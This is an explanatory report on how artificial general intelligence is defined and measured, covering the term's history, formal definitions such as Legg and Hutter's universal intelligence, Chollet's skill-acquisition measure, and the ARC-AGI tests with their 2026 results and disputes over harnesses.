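# What counts as artificial general intelligence, and whether human intelligence is computation plus data

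## Where the term came from and what the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system with broad cognitive ability at roughly the human level or above. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading medical scans. Nobody has settled how broad the ability must be or which people it should be compared with, so one researcher can count a machine as AGI while another thinks it falls well short. The question now matters in practice because OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its model Astra might be AGI or close to it, as the journalist George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

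An older dispute about human intelligence underlies the one over how to define AGI. Some hold that human intelligence is only computation applied to enough data, a view this report calls the computation-plus-data thesis. Others hold that a body, a life to maintain or a culture is part of intelligence, and that a computer would lack it however much data it had. The two disputes are easy to confuse because someone who says "that is not AGI" may mean either that a system fails at certain tasks or that no system of its kind could ever qualify.

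In 2023, Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, showed "sparks" of AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the parties to the dispute that followed largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the present confusion about whether AGI is here, near or even possible to people using different definitions without saying so. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also likens intelligence to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, a term of praise with several parts that rival groups apply in their own way while knowing that others apply it differently. That comparison may be too pessimistic, because once someone fixes a definition, whether a given system meets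 it is often an ordinary question of fact.

### From Turing's question to a name

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical groundwork for the digital computer, had the same problem with the word "think". He opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by asking whether machines can think, then replaced the question with a game, because answering it from the ordinary meaning of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five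 minutes.

The game tested breadth, since the interrogator could ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move. Turing deliberately left out the body. He counted it an advantage that typed messages drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person. Much of the disagreement from opponents of the computation-plus-data thesis is about whether any such line exists.

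Five years later John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon coined the name "artificial intelligence" in a research proposal. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) quotes their conjecture that people could in principle describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They aimed for general intelligence from the start. Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024). No such machine came, and by the 1990s most researchers had turned to narrower problems, with successes such as IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Those who still talked about thinking machines risked their reputations. "People thought you were a nutcase,"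 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Scientific American.

The first person known to have used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" was outside that circle. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle.

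The phrase did not catch on until others came up with it again. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". They knew the title would annoy people, since narrow AI is real too, so Goertzel asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says he did not love the term but liked its echo of the "g factor", the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. A workshop followed in 2006, and a yearly conference began in 2008. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013) that the workshop made him realise how many researchers had AGI projects they kept quiet about.

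The new name was a protest against the way most AI research was done. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel complained that most of the field built programs for single specialities, assuming that solutions to isolated problems would add up to a mind. They thought this was much less true than their colleagues believed, because the best way to build one ability alone is often a poor way to build it as part of a whole. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" for everyone else's research, and that supposedly narrow goals such as game-playing later helped advance the field.

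Even in these first years, the phrase had more than one meaning. Gubrud's test was whether a machine could replace a person at work. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for the same book, Peter Voss (2002) defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything in principle, and emphasized acquiring skills over having them. His first goal was roughly animal-level cognition, so a machine that learned as flexibly as a dog would have met it but failed Gubrud's test.

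Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear that robots would keep struggling with doorknobs and laundry. AGI came to mean mastering cognitive tasks, and later doing whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

### Strong AI, consciousness and superintelligence

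Writers often use "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI, but the philosopher John Searle gave the term a different meaning. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) defines weak AI as the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that its program thereby explains how people understand them. Searle attacked that view with his Chinese room thought experiment. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a man who storms out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger. Strong AI in Searle's sense doesn't depend on how many kinds of task a machine can do. If Schank's program had understood its stories, strong AI would have been true of a very narrow machine. And if Searle is right, a machine could do every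 job in the economy without understanding any of it.

Consciousness is also a separate matter. Gubrud wrote that his systems did not have to be "conscious", and Turing granted that there was a mystery about consciousness but did not think that anyone had to solve it before asking how a machine would do in his game. Pennachin and Goertzel, among the founders of the AGI field, blurred the distinction early by including in their description of AGI a program with its own "worries" and "feelings". People still blur it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean either superintelligence or something about a soul or consciousness.

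Superintelligence is a higher level of intelligence than AGI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition as an intellect significantly above humanity's in all practical domains, including scientific creativity and social skill. Goertzel and other early AGI researchers expected machines to reach the human level and keep improving, since they saw nothing special about that level.

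Level of performance and breadth are separate dimensions, and a system can be high on one and low on the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, since it multiplies better than any human being and does almost nothing else. The first large language models were weak but broad. They wrote clumsily and made constant mistakes, yet a user could ask them for a recipe, a translation or a piece of code. Agüera y Arcas concludes that AGI arrived with them, which is true only if the definition requires breadth but not human-level performance. A required level is also hard to set, because one system can perform very differently on different tasks. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* noted in 2025 that models could answer doctoral-level science questions correctly and still miscount the r's in "strawberry".

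### Computation, language models and tests

Turing explained computation by describing a human clerk who has a supply of paper and must follow a book of rules exactly. A digital computer does the same work with a store (the paper and the rule book), a unit that carries out single operations, and a control that takes the instructions in the right order. One instruction might add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302. Another might jump to a different instruction if some position contains a zero, which lets the machine repeat steps until a condition is met. With enough storage and speed, one such machine can imitate any other, whatever it is made of. Turing pointed out that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design was wholly mechanical, so the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers is only a superficial likeness.

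A large language model (LLM) is a computation of this sort with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers give it a stretch of text, have it assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and adjust the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text, then usually train the model further by rewarding good answers. To use it as an agent, they connect it to software that carries out the commands it writes, such as searching the web or running a program, and returns the results so the model can continue. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word is special, though it looks as narrow a task as chess, because doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

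Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. As with school exams, a score can reflect memory if the model has encountered the questions before. David Rein of the research group METR told Science News that the benchmarks companies report allow reasonable comparisons between models but show little about what those models can do in the real world.

A score also depends on the harness, the software that controls a model's input, memory and access to tools. A speaker on a World Science Festival panel attributed most of the progress of the previous couple of years to the harness, with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. To test this strong claim, someone would have to run the same model with and without the harness, and run older and newer models in the same harness.

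### Three readings of the computation-plus-data thesis

People who say that intelligence is "just computation plus data" may mean any of three things. The possibility reading is that some computation, given some data, could match human cognitive performance. The explanatory reading is that human intelligence is itself computation over data. The engineering reading is that today's methods will produce AGI if developers supply more computing power and data.

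Turing held the possibility reading and proposed programming a child's mind and educating it, rather than programming an adult's. He hoped that the child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He guessed that a machine would need to store no more than about a billion binary digits to play his game well, half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. He conceded that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view. The explanatory reading is close to the second half of Searle's strong AI, the claim that programs explain human understanding. It implies the possibility reading, since if people are computing, some computation can do what people do. The reverse does not hold, because a machine might match human performance in a way that no brain does.

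Goertzel's position shows how different the possibility and engineering readings are. He and Pennachin wrote that AGI appears "by all known science to be quite possible", and he expects machines to overtake people. Yet after using Astra, he told Musser that it only did faster what he could do himself and that it lacked a creative spark. Someone who also held that no quantity of extra chips or text would supply that spark would reject the engineering reading outright but could still accept the possibility reading. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, leans the same way for a different reason. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading, so he sees a model's need for the whole internet as a sign that something is missing.

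Different evidence bears on each reading. One working machine would prove the possibility reading, but the failures of existing machines are only weak evidence against it. To refute it, a critic needs an argument that humans have some ability no computation could reproduce. Turing considered one such argument, based on Gödel's theorem and related results about the limits of machines, and replied that nobody had shown human minds to be free of the same limits.

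The explanatory reading depends mainly on evidence about how children learn, how brains are organised, and which abilities people lose after brain injury. Musser gives the example that people with brain damage can lose the use of words and still do mathematics or play chess, whereas in LLMs, according to Agüera y Arcas, linguistic and reasoning abilities cannot be cleanly separated. If both observations are right, even a flawless LLM would be weak evidence that human thought works the way the LLM does.

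The useful measurements for the engineering reading are how performance changes as developers add computing power and data with everything else held fixed, and whether the gains carry over to work that no benchmark covers. But "today's methods" and "AGI" need to be defined first. The panel speaker's point about loops and interpreters is a serious objection if the engineering reading concerns scale alone, but not if "today's methods" include the harness. And without a definition of AGI, nobody can say whether any method is enough to produce it.

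## Defining intelligence as success across many environments

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", co-wrote a well-known mathematical definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would work for a person, a dog or a chess computer, so they could not base it on human language or an average human score. They condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into the statement that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and then turned that statement into an equation.

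### The formula

In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning a dollar when it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter used rewards, much as animal trainers use food, because they did not want to assume that the agent understands instructions.

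Legg and Hutter believed that almost any game, problem or test fits this framework. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, doubts that it suits image generators, which often have no clear goal or reward, though a viewer's rating could serve as the reward.

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons.
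- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. It depends on the computer that runs the program, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
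- 2 to the power of −K(μ) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of description halves it.
- Σ means that the weighted rewards from all the environments in E are added up.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that IQ tests already reward using this principle. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58.

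A toy example shows how much an agent's measured intelligence depends on the weights given to different environments. Suppose there are only three environments: a coin game, a game of pressing two buttons alternately, and chess. A specialist plays perfect chess and scores 0 elsewhere, while a generalist scores 0.3 in all three.

| Environment | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward | Length and weight on machine 1 | Length and weight on machine 2 |
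|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 0 | 0.3 | 2 bits, 1/4 | 5 bits, 1/32 |
| Button game | 0 | 0.3 | 3 bits, 1/8 | 3 bits, 1/8 |
| Chess | 1 | 0.3 | 5 bits, 1/32 | 2 bits, 1/4 |
| Specialist's score | | | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Generalist's score | | | 0.12 | 0.12 |

If every environment counted equally, the specialist would beat the generalist by 1 to 0.9. On machine 1, chess has a long description and therefore a small weight, so the generalist wins easily. Machine 2 has chess almost built in, so a very short program describes it. This raises the specialist's score eightfold and leaves the generalist's unchanged, which reverses the ranking of the same two agents.

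Legg and Hutter ranked several agents by this kind of reasoning. Deep Blue scores very low because it only plays chess. A crude program does better by keeping a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and trying a random action a tenth of the time. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which no computer can run, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment, starts from the weights in the formula, revises them as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

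Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would rank. They suggested that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling the human senses. The equation ranks agents but does not specify a score at which AGI begins, and nobody can set that threshold at the human level without knowing the human score.

### Objections and replies

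No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact score. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks instead, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. For practical tests, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. Legg (2011) took up this work in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and conceded that building a practical test was "not straightforward".

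The weights also heavily favour simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet performance in the rest determines nearly the whole score. An agent could therefore rank high by solving puzzles much simpler than an ordinary job. Legg and Hutter defend the weights by appealing to Occam's razor, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that defence.

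The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. If a program of c bits lets one machine imitate a second, switching from the second to the first lengthens descriptions by at most c bits, which lowers weights by at most a factor of 2^c. In the toy example, three bits were enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter admitted that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

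Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad the effect can be when nothing restricts the choice of reference machine. They describe an environment where the action AIXI would choose first leads to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever, and any other action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 for ever. Some reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, so AIXI scores close to 0 on that machine, while any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. They used a similar construction to prove that any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. They call the score, which comes from Hutter's own definition, "entirely subjective".

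Leike and Hutter acknowledge that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. Without one, it is hard to defend the measure by arguing that a natural machine would give sensible scores. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that no stable set of weights exists. Requiring a short translation to and from a standard machine would mean having to justify the choice of standard machine.

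*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers another reply, that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences because its influence on the predictions fades as data accumulate. This works for prediction but not for the intelligence score. An agent learns only about the actions it tries, and Leike and Hutter showed that bad starting weights can stop AIXI from ever exploring. The examiner's weights are also part of the score's definition, so no amount of data corrects them.

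Some rankings may still be useful despite these results. Legg and Hutter found that natural choices of machine made little difference to how their simple agents ranked. But one advanced system's narrow lead over another might come entirely from the choice of machine.

The formula also leaves out how much computation an agent uses. An agent that moves at once gets the same score as one that computes for a million years before making the same move. Leike and Hutter proved that a large enough look-up table of AIXI's early actions scores almost as well as AIXI. Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds.

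In their view, adding limited resources to the definition is superfluous if physics imposes the limits anyway, and wrong if some new kind of computing removes them, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level reasoning would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. However, the score does reflect how quickly an agent learns from experience.

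### The anytime test

José Hernández-Orallo had already used related mathematics to build a usable test, called the C-test. It uses letter puzzles graded by a computable measure of complexity. One puzzle of complexity 12 asks for the missing letter in a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _. The answer is g, because two series alternate. Legg and Hutter thought the test gave reasonable results with people, but objected that the person taking it only observes a pattern and never acts on an environment that responds.

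Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed a test with environments that respond to the test-taker's actions. They wanted it to suit any animal, person or machine, however slow or fast. They called it "anytime" because an examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, though a longer test gives a more accurate one.

To make this possible, they replaced K with a computable measure. They required environments that react immediately, distinguish between agents and are balanced in the score an agent can expect. The test adjusts its difficulty to the agent's level, so agents don't waste time on tasks that are much too easy or too hard. Complex environments count for more than in Legg and Hutter's formula, and two of the four versions of the test take time into account.

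The design therefore answers much of the criticism about computability, simple environments and time, but the problem of the reference machine remains. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say their test measures general intelligence if "unbiased universal machines" generate the environments, but Leike and Hutter's results leave it unclear what would make a machine unbiased.

### Limited resources as part of intelligence

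In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, an intelligent system must adapt to its surroundings without knowing everything relevant and without enough time or memory to work everything out.

AIXI, the agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, does not meet Wang's condition because it has unlimited computing power. A sorting program with all the instructions and time it needs does not meet it either. Wang thinks this agrees with ordinary usage, since most people do not call such a program intelligent.

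The disagreement is partly about what a definition is for. Legg and Hutter want to measure what a machine can achieve, by whatever means. Wang wants a definition that also guides researchers in building an intelligent machine, and a definition satisfied by an impossibly large table gives them little guidance.

Wang's definition provides no score, and he doubts that a single number could measure intelligence. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that people may be able to say that one system is more intelligent than another without being able to measure intelligence, because some pairs of systems may not be comparable and intelligence may have no natural unit. Crosby and Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), accept much of his definition but want success at tasks to play a slightly larger role, as it does when people call an animal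 or an expert intelligent. Otherwise, a system that kept adapting but did everything badly might still qualify as intelligent.

In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) builds on Wang's idea and objects that Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a property of software. The same program can succeed or fail depending on the hardware that runs it and the environment it acts in. He makes the same objection to François Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns new skills.

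Bennett therefore considers hardware, software, environment and goals together. He calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and others too. Adaptability includes needing less data and energy. In his view, an AGI is an artificial scientist, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It has to set priorities, plan, run useful experiments and learn about cause and effect.

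Bennett also disputes that simplicity is the right guide to generality. He prefers the hypothesis that constrains behaviour least while still meeting the requirements. In experiments on binary arithmetic, choosing hypotheses this way improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing the simplest ones. This is evidence against relying on Occam's razor alone, but it comes from very small problems.

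Bennett's way of comparing systems needs no weights, but it often can't rank two systems. If a program and a chemist can each do some tasks the other can't, neither is more adaptable. Bennett criticises human-level definitions as centred on people and hard to quantify, yet his own threshold for AGI depends on what a human scientist can do.

### AGI relative to tasks and a budget

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that nobody can say whether a system is AGI without specifying the possible tasks, how likely each is to come up, how to measure performance, and the budget. The budget covers computing power, memory, practice, time and tool use. Universal intelligence has much the same structure, but its weights depend on the reference machine and it sets no limit on computing.

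Majumdar's definition has nine requirements. The agent must:

- do well on most tasks
- become competent after limited practice
- benefit from earlier tasks
- combine its skills
- withstand specified changes to a task
- pursue high-level goals
- do better with tools
- judge its own chances of success accurately
- keep within set constraints

Each requirement has a threshold or tolerance that someone must choose.

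The main theorem is that the same agent can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. To prove it, Majumdar takes a task that the agent does well and one that it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two results. The agent then passes if only the first task ever comes up and fails if only the second does. The result follows almost directly from the definition, but it means that a system can't be called AGI in this sense without naming the tasks.

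Majumdar also uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter had answered a similar objection by pointing out that their formula gives some problems more weight than others. Their reply is correct, but it supports Majumdar's point that generality depends on how one weights the problems.

Some of the stronger claims go further than their proofs. Majumdar says that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop an agent from being AGI. But the proof adds a task that the agent fails and makes it more common than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5 per cent of tasks, an agent that never failed before falls short only when the new task makes up more than 5 per cent of the mix, which is not an arbitrarily small change. A theorem against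 universal robustness has a similar gap, because its proof works only if the definition allows no failures.

Majumdar also argues that no program can correctly decide for every agent whether it is AGI, so no agent can reliably certify itself by such a method. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of all programs from their code. The theorem concerns programs that may run for ever, but Majumdar's agents have limited time and memory, so applying it to them requires a further argument, which the proof does not supply. Even if the conclusion is right, an examiner who has chosen the mix of tasks can still estimate how often a particular agent fails by testing it on a thousand tasks drawn at random from that mix.

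Majumdar concludes that predicting when AGI will arrive is a "category error". That criticism is fair when forecasters do not specify what the system must do. But if they specify the tasks, the acceptable failure rate and the budget, their forecasts can turn out to be right or wrong.

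## Defining intelligence as the efficiency of learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's formula rewards success however an agent achieves it, so a gigantic look-up table can score almost as well as AIXI. The AI researcher François Chollet rejected this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building the right strategy into a program, or by letting the program practise until it has met nearly every situation that could come up. A chess program developed in either way may play superbly and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge.

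### Chollet's measure

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{difficulty of generalisation}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

- Difficulty of generalisation is how far the task goes beyond what the learner's practice covered.
- Priors are what the learner already knew about the task at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives while practising.

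Suppose Anna and Ben both learn an unfamiliar card game until they win 80 per cent of their matches. In made-up units, the difficulty is 6 for both, and both start with priors of 1. Anna practises for a few evenings, which counts as 2 units of experience, so she scores 6/(1 + 2) = 2. Ben practises for months, which counts as 11 units, so he scores 6/(1 + 11) = 0.5. A program that wins just as often with no practice, because its developer gave it priors of 12, scores 6/(12 + 0) = 0.5. All three would score the same on a test of skill alone.

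Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of shortest programs, like K in Legg and Hutter's formula, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Someone also has to choose the tasks to average over, and Chollet chose tasks within the human range.

### The first two ARC tests

Chollet turned this idea into a test in 2019 by publishing a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule, different for every puzzle, turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker then gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Solving the puzzles takes only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have by about age four and which includes the ideas that objects persist and that one shape can be inside another.

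The test therefore tries to keep priors and experience roughly equal for everyone, so that differences in score reflect the ability to generalise. It does not measure each test-taker's actual priors.

Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3-preview passed 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The best competition entry that year scored 24 per cent.

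Chollet's argument that developers can raise a model's skill with more training data soon applied to his own tests. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) wrote that it believed something like this had happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence was that Google's Gemini 3 had correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained neither the colours nor the name of the test. This suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it does not show how much that raised its score.

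### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to do it. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

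Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, to make training on imitations of the public games less useful.

To set a human standard, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, with no instructions and one attempt each. For every level, ARC Prize ranked those who finished it by the number of actions they took, and used the middle person's count as the baseline. If an even number of people finished, it used the higher of the two middle counts.

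An AI's score depends on how its actions compare with this baseline. For level *l*, let *h* be the human number of actions and *a* the AI's. If the AI finishes the first *k* of a game's *n* levels, then

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

$$\text{game score} = \min\left(\frac{1 + \dots + k}{1 + \dots + n},\ \frac{1 \cdot S_1 + \dots + n \cdot S_n}{1 + \dots + n}\right)$$

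Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, an unfinished level scores 0, and the total is the average over all games. The formula in the original paper instead applies the cap before squaring.

Squaring penalises wasted actions heavily. An AI that finishes all five levels of a game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. Because of the cap, an AI that needs half as many actions as people scores no higher than one that needs 7 per cent fewer.

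The score counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason for an hour before a move without lowering its score. In Chollet's terms, the score accounts for the experience a player gathers inside the game but not the training before it.

ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable" by people, meaning that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 human plays of the public games, of which 145 (42 per cent) ended in a solution. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48 per cent on these games. momom2, a pseudonymous writer on the forum site GreaterWrong, complained that ARC Prize had designed the metric to guarantee high human scores and punish anything below them. The complaint is fair if someone reads 100 per cent as an ordinary person's score.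 A score of 100 per cent is closer to what a team would get if a typical successful player took over on every level. An AI that scores 100 per cent is doing much better than most of the people tested.

### The results of 2026

At the launch in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5 per cent. Later that spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent.

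GPT-6 Astra came out at the start of September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, one from each of two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes down. It scored 99.9 per cent in the second harness, a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to summarise long histories.

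In an adapter run at its highest reasoning setting, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. In its notes, Astra used its own shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

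Other companies' models caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5 per cent in October, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and GPT-6.2 at 100. Cheaper models were still far behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 5.8 per cent in October. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports how some of the leading models did in the standard harness:

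| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize does not name the harness behind Fable's 97.7 per cent, but it is presumably the adapter, given the much lower standard score.

The ARC Prize 2026 competition has different rules, which require entries to run offline on limited hardware and winners to publish their code. The results came out on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25 per cent, nearly four times the previous year's winning score. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56 per cent, but its $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

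*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using an open-source language model, one graphics card and nine hours of computing. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files they can consult later. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single component.

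### A model or a whole system

OpenAI had started the dispute over harnesses in July, when it objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the model's output to a sixth of its previous length.

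ARC Prize had a good reason for keeping its harness simple. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another game. The harness's designers built it around a few public games, so part of that score reflected their own intelligence. Scores on the public games are especially easy to inflate. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying human moves.

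Even so, a harness without game-specific answers can make a large difference. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had unchanged Claude models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan moves.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded to OpenAI's results by saying that testers should not use harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers, provided testers reported the settings and the cost. This distinction is sensible. OpenAI's adapter gives Astra no hints about the games, only access to its own earlier thoughts, which human players also have.

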